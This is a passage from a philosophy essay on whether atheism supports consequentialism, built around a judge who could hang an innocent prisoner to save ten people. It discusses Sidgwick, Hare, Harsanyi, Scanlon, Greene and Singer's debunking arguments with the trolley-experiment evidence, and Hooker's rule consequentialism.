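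Crisp (2025) accepts a limited form of benevolence. If two acts involve the same injustice but one produces more happiness, Crisp thinks no reasonable person could deny that the extra happiness is a reason to choose that act. But rights, desert or loyalty to one's family may outweigh this reason in other cases. An absolutist can agree with all of this, because the judge's two options do not involve the same injustice.

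Crisp also doubts that thinkers around the world have converged on universal benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism, but Crisp points out that these traditions base kindness on people's roles or on reciprocity, which is very different from an impersonal duty to maximise welfare.

### Hare's argument from universalisability

R. M. Hare tried to reach utilitarianism by starting from the meaning of "ought" rather than from Sidgwick's intuitions. He thought moral judgments are prescriptive, so anyone who sincerely accepts that they ought to do something is telling themselves to do it. He also thought moral judgments are universalisable, which means anyone who makes one must make the same judgment about every relevantly similar case, whoever is in it.

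The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes an example from Hare's book *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B may want to imprison A. But if B says "I ought to imprison A", B must also prescribe that C imprison B, which B is unlikely to want. The argument applies even if B has no debts, because B must still say what should happen if B were in A's position.

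Fanatics could escape this argument by accepting their own suffering. Someone who wants to burn heretics, for example, might agree to be burned if they turned out to be one. In the 1970s Hare tried to close this gap by arguing that people who fully imagine being in somebody else's position acquire preferences about it as strong as that person's own. He also treated moral ideals as preferences, so that people who put their ideals above others' stronger preferences are guilty of a kind of egoism. He concluded that anyone making a moral judgment must weigh everybody's preferences as if they were all their own, and choose the principle that satisfies them best.

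The judge would imagine being the prisoner and then each of the ten people in the street. If all eleven want equally strongly to live, ten preferences favour the hanging and one opposes it. In *Rights, Utility, and Universalization*, Hare (1985) found it mysterious that critics who believe in a right to equal concern object when utilitarians give equal weight to equal interests.

But absolutists can universalise too. "No judge may hang an innocent person" applies to every judge, and an absolutist can sincerely accept it even for a case in which they are one of the ten. Hare would say this absolutist gives their own ideal too much weight. The absolutist will reply that the prohibition is not one of their preferences, any more than a belief about arithmetic is. Hare could treat it as a preference because he denied that there are moral facts for it to describe, so his argument depends on rejecting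 objectivism as well as universalisability.

Baron (2023), in *Richard M. Hare*, is sympathetic to Hare but thinks a fanatic could still disregard the preferences they would have as a heretic. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related doubt. If you imagine being Napoleon, you may have mixed feelings about Waterloo, but it is hard to see why logic would require you to want him to win in the imagined case. Hare also accepted that people can avoid his argument by not making moral judgments.

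The philosopher J. J. C. Smart combined Sidgwick's utilitarianism with a theory of moral language like Hare's. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he praised Sidgwick's account of act utilitarianism but rejected the idea that people know its principles by intuition. His position shows that someone can be a consequentialist without being an objectivist about morality.

### Harsanyi's two theorems

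Sidgwick and Hare assumed that the good of different people adds up, and the economist John Harsanyi tried to prove it. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains his two main results, which both use "utility" in a technical sense. Suppose you prefer bananas to strawberries and strawberries to coconuts. If a strawberry is worth as much to you as a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, then your utility for a strawberry is 0.7, on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. According to expected utility theory, rational people prefer the gamble with the highest expected utility.

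Harsanyi's impartial-observer theorem assumes that one prospect is morally better than another if a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer it, given an equal chance of taking anyone's place. The observer is rational in the sense of following expected utility theory. The observer is sympathetic in the sense that, when imagining life in someone's place and with that person's tastes, they rank prospects as that person does. Harsanyi proved that such an observer ranks outcomes by people's average utility, on suitable scales. If there are n people, the value of an outcome x is

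V(x) = (u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)) / n

Suppose outcome A gives each of two people a utility of 4, while outcome B gives one of them 9 and the other 1. An observer with an equal chance of being either person expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4 from A and ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5 from B, and so prefers B.

The American philosopher John Rawls made a similar thought experiment famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he used it to choose the basic principles of a society and did not let the choosers rely on probabilities. Under his maximin rule, they choose the option that makes the worst position as good as possible. The worst position has a utility of 4 in A and 1 in B, so they choose A. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this rule extreme. The choosers would still have to pick A if B gave one person 3.9 and the other a million.

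Harsanyi's aggregation theorem shows, without an imaginary observer, that moral value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if three assumptions hold. The first two are that each person's own evaluations follow expected utility theory and that moral evaluations do too. The third, which economists call ex ante Pareto, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. Mongin (1994) quotes Harsanyi's remark that this theorem is less informative about morality than his observer theorem, but that its assumptions are "almost trivial".

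The main step of the proof is fairly simple. Suppose Ann wants an apple and Bob wants a strawberry, and give a value of zero to the outcome in which neither gets anything. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both of them their fruit and tails gives them nothing. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and tails gives Bob his strawberry. Each of them has a 50% chance of fruit either way, so ex ante Pareto implies that the two tosses are equally good:

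½ V(both) + ½ × 0 = ½ V(only Ann) + ½ V(only Bob)

Therefore V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Bob). People who care about equality may object to this, because one toss always leaves Ann and Bob equal and the other never does. If they accept it, and agree that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, it follows that everyone's utility counts equally.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that adding utilities is not the same as adding well-being, because utilities also reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose two people have well-being of 4 and 4 in outcome A, and 9 and 1 in outcome B, and that utility is the square root of well-being. Their utilities are then 2 and 2 in A, and 3 and 1 in B, so the two outcomes are equally good even though B contains more well-being. If utility reflected slightly more caution about risk, A would be better. A moral theory that ranks outcomes this way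 gives priority to people who are badly off, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

Harsanyi's theorems support utilitarianism only if, for each person, keeping a moderate amount of well-being is exactly as good as tossing a coin for double or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this sounds implausible but think it could be defensible. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen in another way. They assume that a utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, then prove that anyone who meets those conditions must use a weighted utilitarian sum.

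This dispute matters less in the judge's case. If you had an equal chance of being the prisoner or any of the ten people in the street, you would have a 10 in 11 chance of surviving if the judge hanged the prisoner, and a 1 in 11 chance if the judge refused. Caution would not change your choice, since the worst outcome is death either way. Before they knew who would be the prisoner, all eleven people would have had a reason to want the judge to hang the prisoner.

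This may be the best argument a consequentialist can offer the prisoner, because it appeals to his own interests. But he never agreed to the gamble, and by the time the judge has to decide, the prisoner knows he will lose.

### Premises that unbelief does not supply

None of these arguments has a premise about God, but their conclusions do not follow from God's nonexistence. An unbeliever who thinks on utilitarian grounds that the judge should hang the prisoner has to accept several claims besides God's nonexistence.

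- Only welfare matters. Ross thought that a promise or a person's innocence can matter apart from any effect on welfare. Moore was a consequentialist but also valued beauty, so consequentialists can do without this claim. They must then consider whether injustice itself makes an outcome worse.
- Welfare adds up across people. Harsanyi's theorems support this claim, but only for people who accept his assumptions and think that different people's welfare is comparable. Grisez and Tollefsen deny that human lives have a common measure, and an atheist could deny it too.
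- People must always produce more good when they can. There are other ways to respond to something valuable. Someone who values friendship need not betray a friend so that two strangers can become friends.
- Value is the same from every standpoint. Egoists deny this, and so do many parents, who think they have reasons to help their own children that strangers don't have. A judge may likewise have a special reason not to kill, which differs from the reason everyone has to want fewer killings.

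Giving up belief in God may remove an objection to some of these claims, but it is not a reason to accept them. A consequentialist could say that everybody agrees that suffering matters, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to add something else. But most people also agree that the prisoner's innocence matters, so consequentialists need a reason to keep one conviction and drop the other.

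### The separateness of persons

Rawls complained that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It makes sense to have a painful filling today to avoid worse toothache next month, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians reason about a whole society in the same way, but the prisoner gets nothing in return for his death. Robert Nozick added in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that society is not a being that makes sacrifices for its own good, because there are only individual people with their own lives.

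This objection applies to all three arguments. Sidgwick modelled universal good on the good of one person, even though he called the distinction between individuals fundamental. Hare turned a conflict between people into a conflict among one person's preferences. Harsanyi's observer accepts a risk of losing for a chance of winning, but the prisoner loses without having had that chance.

Utilitarians can reply that ten such losses are worse than one, even if nothing makes up for the prisoner's loss. Most people reason like this about a rescuer who can reach only one of two sinking boats. The ten people in the street are separate persons too, and they get nothing in return for dying if the judge refuses. Rawls's objection therefore shows that utilitarians need to defend the step from one life to many, but not that the hanging is wrong.

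Derek Parfit questioned how deep the distinction between persons is. He argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's survival consists in connections between experiences, with no further fact such as a soul. In a passage that Crisp quotes, Parfit says that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel until he changed his view, and that he then felt closer to other people. If he is right, the boundaries between lives may matter less than Rawls thought.

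However, the same view makes it less obvious why people should care about their own future. Sidgwick asked why, if the self is only a series of feelings, one part of the series should care more about another part than about any other series. This is a problem for egoists, but it also weakens the comparison between universal good and the good of one person, because it is no longer clear that the person who suffers now is the one who benefits later.

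### Scanlon's alternative

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered a different account of impartiality in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his view, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare individuals' objections to it one at a time, without adding them up. In Scanlon's example, equipment has fallen on Jones at a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer would lose nearly as much as Jones, so his colleagues must free him, however many people are watching.

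If this theory is coherent, Hare was wrong to think that equal concern leads directly to utilitarianism. But the theory doesn't clearly protect the prisoner. He can object to a principle that lets judges execute innocent people, because he will die under it, but each of the ten can object just as strongly to a principle that forbids such executions. Scanlon thinks that when rescuers face equally strong claims, they should save the larger number, so the prisoner needs a stronger objection than any of the ten has.

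The obvious objection is that the judge would be using him. Scanlon's theory allows this objection, because people may object to how others treat them and not only to how much they lose. But Kant and Nagel relied on much the same idea, and Scanlon gives consequentialists who were unconvinced by them no new reason to accept it.

### Consequentialists who believed in God

Consequentialism is compatible with belief in God. Baggett (2023), in *God and Ethics*, describes George Berkeley and William Paley as theological utilitarians. Paley, an English clergyman, argued in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785) that God wants people to be happy, so they can discover God's will by asking whether an act tends to increase the general happiness. For Paley, God's will makes such acts obligatory, and the hope of heaven gives people a motive to do them.

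Berkeley started from a similar idea but arrived at absolute prohibitions. In *Passive Obedience* (1712), which Geach found very close to his own view, Berkeley argued that God promotes human well-being through general laws, and that people must never break the negative ones, such as the law against rebellion. So philosophers who agreed that God aims at human happiness could still disagree about whether God's laws have exceptions.

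Sidgwick did more than almost anyone to make ethics a secular discipline, but he was not sure that it could do without God. Self-interest and benevolence sometimes conflict unless God rewards people who promote the general happiness. Suppose hanging the prisoner would save the ten people, but his brothers would then kill the judge. The judge would have a benevolent reason to order the hanging and a self-interested reason not to. Sidgwick thought that in such cases practical reason would be "divided against itself", leaving non-rational impulses to decide. He thought people might have to give up the hope of making morality completely rational, though he would not have told them to abandon morality itself.

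Sidgwick did not find it self-evident that God exists or that duty is rewarded, and he knew that wanting these things to be true was little evidence for them. But he left open whether people may assume them to avoid a contradiction between duty and self-interest, since they may accept some principles of science for a similar reason. This conflict is not peculiar to consequentialism, because any duty can leave people worse off. As in Kant's argument from morality to God, God would reward duty without creating it.

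*Elizabeth Anscombe on Rationalism* makes the stronger charge that consequentialism presupposes a divine legislator in its form and the absence of one in its content. The claim about form resembles Anscombe's criticism of the moral "ought". Consequentialists who say that the judge must hang the prisoner, whatever the judge wants, sound as if they are reporting a law. The claim about content recalls Finnis's remark about replacing divine providence with human providence. Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the Universe" also seems to presuppose God, since a universe without God doesn't literally have a point of view.

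Both parts of the charge are doubtful. Paley's theory combines consequentialist content with a divine legislator, so such content requires only that God has issued no absolute prohibitions. The claim about form depends on Anscombe's disputed view that obligation needs a lawgiver, and it would count equally against Kant.

Consequentialists could also give up claims about what people have reason to do. Crisp suggests that people might describe the world using only events and values. They would say that it would be better if a prisoner were no longer suffering, not that someone has a reason to free the prisoner. A claim like this doesn't require a legislator. But Nagel could agree that one death is better than ten, and a consequentialist who says only this has not told the judge to do anything.

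## The argument that absolute rules are a residue of religion or emotion

Consequentialists could try to explain away the common belief that the prisoner's innocence matters by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true. Peter Singer and the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene have both tried this, and their argument can be put in five steps.

1. People believe in rules such as "never kill an innocent person" mainly because breaking them seems wrong in particular cases.
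2. These intuitions come from religious upbringing, or from emotions that evolved in small groups, and people would have them even if they were mistaken.
3. The intuitions are therefore not evidence that the acts are wrong.
4. The belief that five deaths are worse than one comes from reasoning and doesn't have this defect.
5. People should therefore rely on impartial reasoning about outcomes.

Schopenhauer and Anscombe also thought that modern ethics contains remnants of divine law, but they were criticising the idea of moral obligation. Singer keeps that idea and criticises the intuitions that count against consequentialism.

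### Singer on where intuitions come from

Philosophers often argue against utilitarianism by describing a case in which it recommends something terrible. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) mentions a case much like the judge's, in which a sheriff could frame an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen people. Rawls turned this way of arguing into a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their theory and their considered judgments until the two fit. Singer objects that moral theories, unlike scientific ones, do not have to explain data. He argues that they tell people what to do, and that the best one might conflict with all our intuitions.

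Religion has only a small part in Singer's argument. He suggests that people's views on abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia may come from Christianity's dominance of their society for nearly 2,000 years. Someone who has lost their faith may still have intuitions learned from believing parents and teachers. To explain intuitions about killing one person to save more lives, Singer relies on evolution instead.

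His main example is a variation on Foot's tram case. You are standing on a footbridge next to a very large stranger, and can save five people only by pushing the stranger in front of a runaway trolley. Most people think you should not push, although they would turn the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. A Kantian might say that pushing uses the stranger as a means. But in another variation, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large person on the loop. Turning the trolley uses that person as a means too, yet most people approve of it.

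Singer argues that our ancestors could kill each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so people evolved strong emotional reactions against doing so. Railway switches are far too recent for people to have evolved a similar reaction to killing with them. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

The belief that one death is a lesser tragedy than five seems different to Singer. Natural selection favours concern for relatives and for people who reciprocate, but gives us little reason to care about strangers in general. He therefore suggests that this belief may be a "rational intuition", like Sidgwick's axioms.

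### Greene on deontology as rationalization

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene calls a judgment deontological if it is typical of deontologists, such as "It's wrong despite the benefits", even if the person making it isn't a deontologist. He thinks such judgments usually come from emotions that work like an alarm, while consequentialist judgments come from what he calls "cognitive" processes, which weigh several considerations without automatically pushing people towards one action.

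On this view, deontological philosophers resemble people who confabulate, or sincerely invent reasons for something they did from other causes. In one experiment, people choosing between identical pairs of tights tended to pick ones on the right, but explained their choice by praising the knit or elasticity. Greene thinks people who feel they must not push the stranger do the same when they explain the feeling by saying that he has a right not to be pushed.

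Greene also imagines a friend, Alice, who says she likes some of her dates for their wit or kindness. You notice that she has liked every date over six foot four and nobody shorter. You can then suspect that her reasons are rationalizations without examining the reasons themselves. Greene finds it equally suspicious that complicated theories of rights so often agree with our emotions.

He points out that Kant could have explained this agreement, because a wise God might have given people feelings that fit the moral law. Deontologists who do not appeal to God need another explanation of why evolved emotions would match the moral truth. God would then matter for moral knowledge, because he would make people's sense of right and wrong trustworthy. But believers would still have to decide which feelings to trust, since people are also naturally vengeful and hostile to outsiders.

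The philosopher Emilian Mihailov argues that the evidence does not support the kind of confabulation that Greene needs. The experiment with the tights is an imperfect comparison, because nothing about the tights could have justified the choice, whereas pushing someone to their death differs from turning a trolley in several ways that might matter.

### The evidence from trolley cases

Greene and his colleagues scanned nine people in each of two experiments published in 2001, and analysed data from 41 people in a larger study in 2004. Dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, while dilemmas like the switch produced more in areas associated with reasoning. People who approved of harming someone at close range also took longer to answer than people who disapproved, as if they had to overcome an emotional reaction.

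In one of the hardest dilemmas, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry. The soldiers will find and kill everyone unless the baby's parent smothers it. People who approved of smothering the baby showed more activity in brain areas associated with planning and self-control than people who disapproved.

The difference in response times was misleading. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and found that it depended on a few dilemmas in which almost everyone had rejected the proposed action. Greene's chapter describes a dilemma of this type, in which a teenager wants to kill her unwanted newborn baby. People quickly say no because there is so little reason to say yes. When McGuire's team removed such cases, the difference disappeared.

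Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2008, Greene and colleagues found that an extra mental task slowed consequentialist answers but did not make them less common. In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys made people answer quickly while remembering a pattern, then let them reconsider. Most people whose final answer was to sacrifice one person had already given that answer under pressure. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reach such answers by reasoning their way past an emotion.

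There is better evidence that physical force affects people's judgments. In a 2009 study by Greene and colleagues, 31% of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch. An international team repeated the experiments in 45 countries and reported in 2022 that physical force made a difference in every cultural region studied. Few people would say on reflection that using a trapdoor makes killing someone much more acceptable, so at least some reactions to these cases depend on something most of us would consider irrelevant.

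But physical closeness cannot explain all our reactions. In a comment published with Greene's chapter, the legal scholar John Mikhail gives two counterexamples. In one, Luke saves a frail man from a train by throwing him off the track, which injures him. This is as physical as pushing someone off a bridge, but it seems permissible. In the other, Steve can save one man by throwing a switch that will kill five. Throwing the switch seems wrong, even though he would not touch anybody. Mikhail thinks that people unconsciously analyse actions much as lawyers do, and distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. If he is right, their intuitions depend partly on a distinction that many deontologists consider important.

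The judge's case is an even clearer problem for Greene and Singer, because the judge need not touch the prisoner. Signing an order for someone else to carry out is more like throwing a switch than pushing a man off a bridge, yet it still appalls people.

Greene could reply that the prisoner is a particular person, while the ten people are anonymous. He describes an experiment by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein in which some participants lost $10 and others could share their own money with one of them. Donors gave 60% more on average if they had already drawn the recipient's number than if they were about to draw it, although they learned nothing about the person from the number. A similar effect might increase our sympathy for the prisoner. But if we knew the names and faces of all ten people in the street, framing the prisoner probably still wouldn't seem acceptable, even though their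 deaths would seem much worse.

### Sacrificing one person and caring about everyone

Greene and Singer treat willingness to sacrifice one person for five as a sign of impartial reasoning. In 2015, the philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues tested this assumption in four studies. People who were more willing to sacrifice one person also scored higher on psychopathic traits and were more tolerant of unethical behaviour in business. They gave less money to charity and identified less with humanity. They were no more likely than others to think people should make sacrifices to help distant strangers.

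In 2018, Kahane's group proposed measuring two attitudes separately: impartial beneficence, or concern for everyone's good, and instrumental harm, or willingness to hurt some people for the benefit of others. More religious people tended to score higher on the first and lower on the second. A committed utilitarian accepts both, but in most people the two are only loosely connected. Someone who favours hanging the prisoner may therefore have reasoned impartially about all eleven people, or may just be less troubled than others by the thought of killing him.

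Some of Singer's own evidence also suggests that emotion does more than interfere with moral reasoning. He describes people with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion who could still reason but behaved badly. Two who suffered the damage early in life lied, stole and acted violently without remorse.

None of this refutes consequentialism, because a theory can be true even if many people accept its answers for bad reasons. The same is true of deontology, so Greene needs to show that deontological intuitions are unreliable, not merely that they are emotional.

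### What brain scans can contribute

The philosopher Selim Berker argued in 2009 that neuroscience contributes almost nothing to the best version of Greene's argument. In this version, deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal", which is morally irrelevant, so we should give those intuitions no weight. But a brain scan cannot establish that something is morally irrelevant. We have to rely on a moral intuition for that, and once we have, it makes little difference which part of the brain was active.

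Berker also pointed out that a way of thinking can be unreliable because it ignores things that matter. If it matters whether the judge kills someone or merely fails to prevent a killing, a way of thinking that counts only deaths will be unreliable too. To show that counting only deaths is better, a consequentialist has to show that nothing else matters, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

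Singer accepts part of this, writing that Greene's data cannot prove any moral view right or wrong without further moral argument. Greene likewise denies deriving "ought" from "is" and says he is inferring the best explanation of why people become deontologists.

Psychology can still be useful, because people often do not know what influences them. Someone who rejects pushing the man but accepts the trapdoor might have thought they were responding to the man's rights. Learning about the experiments gives them a reason to reconsider. They might decide that the trapdoor is wrong as well, which would make them less consequentialist.

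### Belief in God and absolute rules

Religious people tend to accept more exceptionless rules. In 2013, the psychologists Jared Piazza and Justin Landy asked 290 American adults about 14 kinds of act, including killing, lying and stealing. Participants said whether each was never permissible, permissible if it did more good than harm, or obligatory in that case. More religious people gave less consequentialist answers. The correlation was −0.43, on a scale where 0 means no connection and −1 means a perfect negative one.

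Piazza and Landy also measured belief that morality depends on God's authority. This belief correlated slightly more strongly with people's answers, at −0.48, and once they controlled for it, religiosity no longer clearly predicted the answers. They found a similar pattern among 211 people who responded to 11 more realistic dilemmas, even after controlling for political views and general respect for authority.

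The exception was torture, where religiosity made almost no difference (−0.04). This matters because torture is one of the acts secular philosophers most often want to forbid absolutely. The scale also combined different beliefs about God's role, including that immoral acts are immoral because God forbids them (divine grounding) and that only God reveals the truth about morality (a claim about knowledge). Participants who accepted one usually accepted the other, so the results don't show which belief goes with absolute rules.

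Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017), in *Is saving lives your task or God's?*, gave 489 American adults three options: push a man in front of one runaway boxcar to save five people, turn another boxcar so that it killed one person instead of three, or do nothing. Religiosity scores averaged 2.99 among those who chose to do nothing, 2.64 among those who turned the boxcar, and 1.86 among those who pushed the man. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations between 2.3 and 2.7, so religiosity was a poor guide to an individual's choice. The pattern was similar among 106 Israeli students, most of them Jewish.

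In the American study, 36 of the people who turned the boxcar or did nothing explained their choice by saying that the outcome was up to God or fate, and 35 of them had done nothing. One asked, "who am I to play God?" This resembles the view of Geach and Finnis that people who believe in providence need not take responsibility for how everything turns out. But among highly religious people who gave no such explanation, 44% turned the boxcar and 56% did nothing.

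Believers can disagree just as sharply in real cases. In late 2010, a hospital in Phoenix lost its affiliation with the Catholic Church because its ethics committee had approved an abortion for a woman whose doctors thought she and the fetus would almost certainly die without it. The local bishop excommunicated a nun on the committee, saying that the end does not justify the means.

Barak-Corren and Bazerman also compared answers that 392 Americans gave on either a Saturday or a Sunday. Religious participants were more likely to give deontological answers on Sundays. People who believed in a powerful God who controls events also rated doing nothing as more moral on Sundays, though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers consider this causal evidence that a religious setting affects moral judgment. But different people answered on each day, so this evidence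 is weaker than evidence from an experiment that randomly assigned people to a setting.

### Whether a religious origin discredits a rule

Suppose people reject hanging the prisoner only because they grew up in a Christian society. Whether this discredits their belief depends on whether Christianity is true. If God exists and has revealed that killing the innocent is always wrong, a religious upbringing is a good way to learn it. Anyone who argues that the belief is unreliable because of its religious origins is therefore assuming that there is no such revelation, and the argument cannot persuade a believer.

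Atheists have some reason to distrust a rule whose only support is a revelation they think never happened. But the tradition may have adopted the rule because people could already see that such killings were wrong, as Geach thought they could see that lying is bad. Cicero, who lived before Christianity, also believed in absolute prohibitions. Kant, Gewirth and Nagel gave reasons for restrictions on killing that do not mention God, and a consequentialist has to answer those reasons however the three philosophers were raised.

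The religious version of the argument also threatens consequentialism. The philosopher Folke Tersman pointed out in 2008 that many of the general principles Singer wants to keep are part of the Christian heritage too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite several religions to show that thinkers in different cultures have recognised a duty of universal benevolence. So they cannot reasonably count a religious history in favour of benevolence but against the prohibition on killing the innocent.

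### What atheist philosophers believe

If absolute rules were only a residue of religion, we might expect philosophers who reject religion to become consequentialists. *Philosophers on Philosophy: The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) allows a rough check. It collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world. About 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 19% theism. About 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, compared with 32% for deontology and 37% for virtue ethics, and some chose more than one.

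Even if every consequentialist in the survey was an atheist, more than half of the atheists must have held some other view. Similarly, 56% of respondents thought one should not push the man off the footbridge, while only 22% thought one should, and there were too few theists to account for most of the opposition. About 62% also favoured moral realism, roughly what this debate calls objectivism, so many philosophers must be both atheists and realists.

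These figures show that giving up belief in God does not usually lead philosophers to consequentialism, even though they have had more opportunity than most people to examine their intuitions. They do not show that atheists are right to reject consequentialism. Singer could say that philosophers, like everyone else, keep intuitions from their upbringing. The survey also did not ask about absolute prohibitions, and a philosopher who refuses to push one man to save five might do it to save a million.

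### Applying the argument to consequentialism

Consequentialists need to show that the same argument does not undermine their own starting points. Singer explains why evolution would not have produced equal concern for all human beings. But the belief that five deaths are worse than one also depends on the belief that death is bad, and evolution can easily explain that belief. Animals that did not avoid death and pain would have left fewer descendants. Critics of de Lazari-Radek and Singer make the same objection about the belief that suffering is bad, and the philosopher Sharon Street uses a related argument against all objective moral truths.

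Singer could answer that we know directly that pain is bad because we feel it. That is plausible for our own pain, but it doesn't follow that everyone must minimise pain overall, or may hurt one person to do so. A defender of the prisoner could also claim to see directly that it is wrong to kill him for something he didn't do. The origins of the two beliefs don't show which is true.

Greene recognises that the argument could go too far. People love their own children more than other children partly because of evolution, and he wonders whether learning this should make them uneasy about that preference. He doesn't say where the argument should stop, but he suggests that consequentialist principles, "while not true", are the best available standard for public decisions. This view is much more modest than Sidgwick's. If a public standard doesn't have to be true, people could choose one that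 forbids judges to execute anyone they know to be innocent. Greene would then have to show that his standard would serve them better.

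## What consequentialism offers in place of absolute prohibitions

Consequentialism has one rule without exceptions, that everyone must bring about the best outcome they can. For a realist such as Sidgwick, every case also has a right answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion, though people may be unable to find it because nobody can foresee everything that will follow from an act. Under consequentialism, at least one option is always permissible, since some option is always at least as good as the rest. Nagel, by contrast, thought that people might face situations in which every option is wrong.

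But this rule forbids no particular kind of act. Cummiskey explains the usual complaint in *Consequentialism* (2020), which is that if acts are right because they promote the good, principle alone rules out nothing. The judge must estimate the consequences to know whether to hang the prisoner. Consequentialists have therefore looked for ways to protect the prisoner more firmly.

### Rules of thumb

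The simplest way for consequentialists to replace absolute prohibitions is to separate what makes an act right from the method people use to decide. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) uses sleep to show that aiming directly at a result can be a poor way to get it: people who try hard to fall asleep often stay awake. Similarly, judges who tried to calculate whether framing an innocent person would prevent a riot might do more harm than judges who never framed anyone, because the riot might not happen anyway, the crowd might demand another victim, or the fraud might come out.

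A rule of thumb is only a shortcut, however. A driver who usually takes the motorway has no reason to take it when it is closed. Likewise, a consequentialist judge has no reason to keep the rule if there is good enough evidence that the hanging will save ten people.

Consequentialists often reply that breaking the rule has hidden harmful effects, such as setting a bad precedent. Williams pointed out in *Utilitarianism For and Against* that if an act really is best, anyone who copies it in exactly the same situation will also do what is best. The precedent does harm only when people copy the act in different situations. Such mistakes do happen, and a judge's public ruling could cause many, but a well-hidden fraud would cause few. Williams also complained that people accept very weak evidence for these effects when the effects support the respectable answer.

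Another hidden harm of the hanging is the judge's remorse. But if the hanging was best, utilitarians must regard the remorse as irrational, and it is only one person's suffering against ten deaths. Williams thought they might have to ignore it altogether. In a society where most people are so prejudiced that the presence of a harmless minority distresses them, utilitarians who count this distress may have to favour removing the minority. If they ignore it because it rests on irrational views, they must ignore the judge's remorse too. Counting the judge's horror at the hanging would also require them to count the crowd's rage if the judge refused.

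### Hare's two levels of thinking

Hare wanted moral rules to have a strong hold on people. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished an intuitive level, where people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, from a critical level, where they weigh everyone's preferences. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias would need only critical thinking. People are ignorant, hurried and biased in their own favour, so they should usually follow their intuitive principles. They need critical thinking to choose which principles to teach and to decide what to do when principles conflict.

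Hare approved of the revulsion that well-brought-up people feel at the thought of breaking these principles. A judge who felt it would not start calculating how many lives the hanging might save. Hare could also explain why the case appals us. Our intuitions suit the ordinary world, where a judge who thinks it necessary to frame somebody is almost certainly mistaken, but philosophers stipulate that this judge is right.

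Hare's theory makes the judge's character firm, but the hanging could still be right. If an archangel would approve of it, a judge who refuses acts wrongly out of good habits. A judge who accepted the theory could promise the prisoner never to hang him, but could not tell him that hanging him would always be wrong.

### Hooker's ideal code

In Brad Hooker's theory, an act is wrong if it violates the code of rules whose internalisation by the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation has the greatest expected value (quoted in Woollard 2022, *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*). Hooker measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off. Internalising a rule means making it part of one's outlook and motives, and the difficulty of internalising a code counts against it.

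The judge should therefore ask what would happen if people generally accepted that judges may frame the innocent to prevent riots. Defendants would fear the courts, and mobs would learn that threats work. The best code probably forbids the hanging, in which case it would be wrong even if it saved more lives than it took. The prisoner could not have this protection under Hare's theory.

But Hooker thinks the best code also contains an overriding rule to prevent disasters, because keeping the other rules could sometimes be catastrophic. What counts as a disaster depends on which rule someone would have to break. Woollard points out that if the standard were the same for every rule, either nobody would be allowed to break a promise to save a life, or anyone would be allowed to cut off one person's legs to save another's life. Preventing ten deaths may not justify hanging an innocent person,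 but preventing the destruction of a city probably would.

The philosopher Leonard Kahn tested this clause with a story about a demon who will torture eight million people in London for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. Kahn then reduced the number of victims one by one. He argued that the threat stops being a disaster at some exact number, because at any given number, allowing everyone to break the rule either does more good than harm or does not.

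Woollard thinks John should lie to save even one person from a year of torture, so the example needs a worse act, such as cutting off Harriet's finger. More importantly, Woollard doubts that the best code would contain an exact number. People would find it hard to internalise a rule that drew a huge moral distinction between almost identical cases, just as they would struggle to believe that pain matters differently on Tuesdays. So in some cases there would be no definite answer about whether John may act.

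Woollard counts this vagueness in the theory's favour, and it matches how most people think. But the vagueness will disappoint a judge who wants a firm rule, and it weakens the claim that consequentialism has an answer to every case. In practice, Hooker's rule resembles threshold deontology, although he justifies both the rule and its exception by their expected results.

### Building the prohibition into the ranking of outcomes

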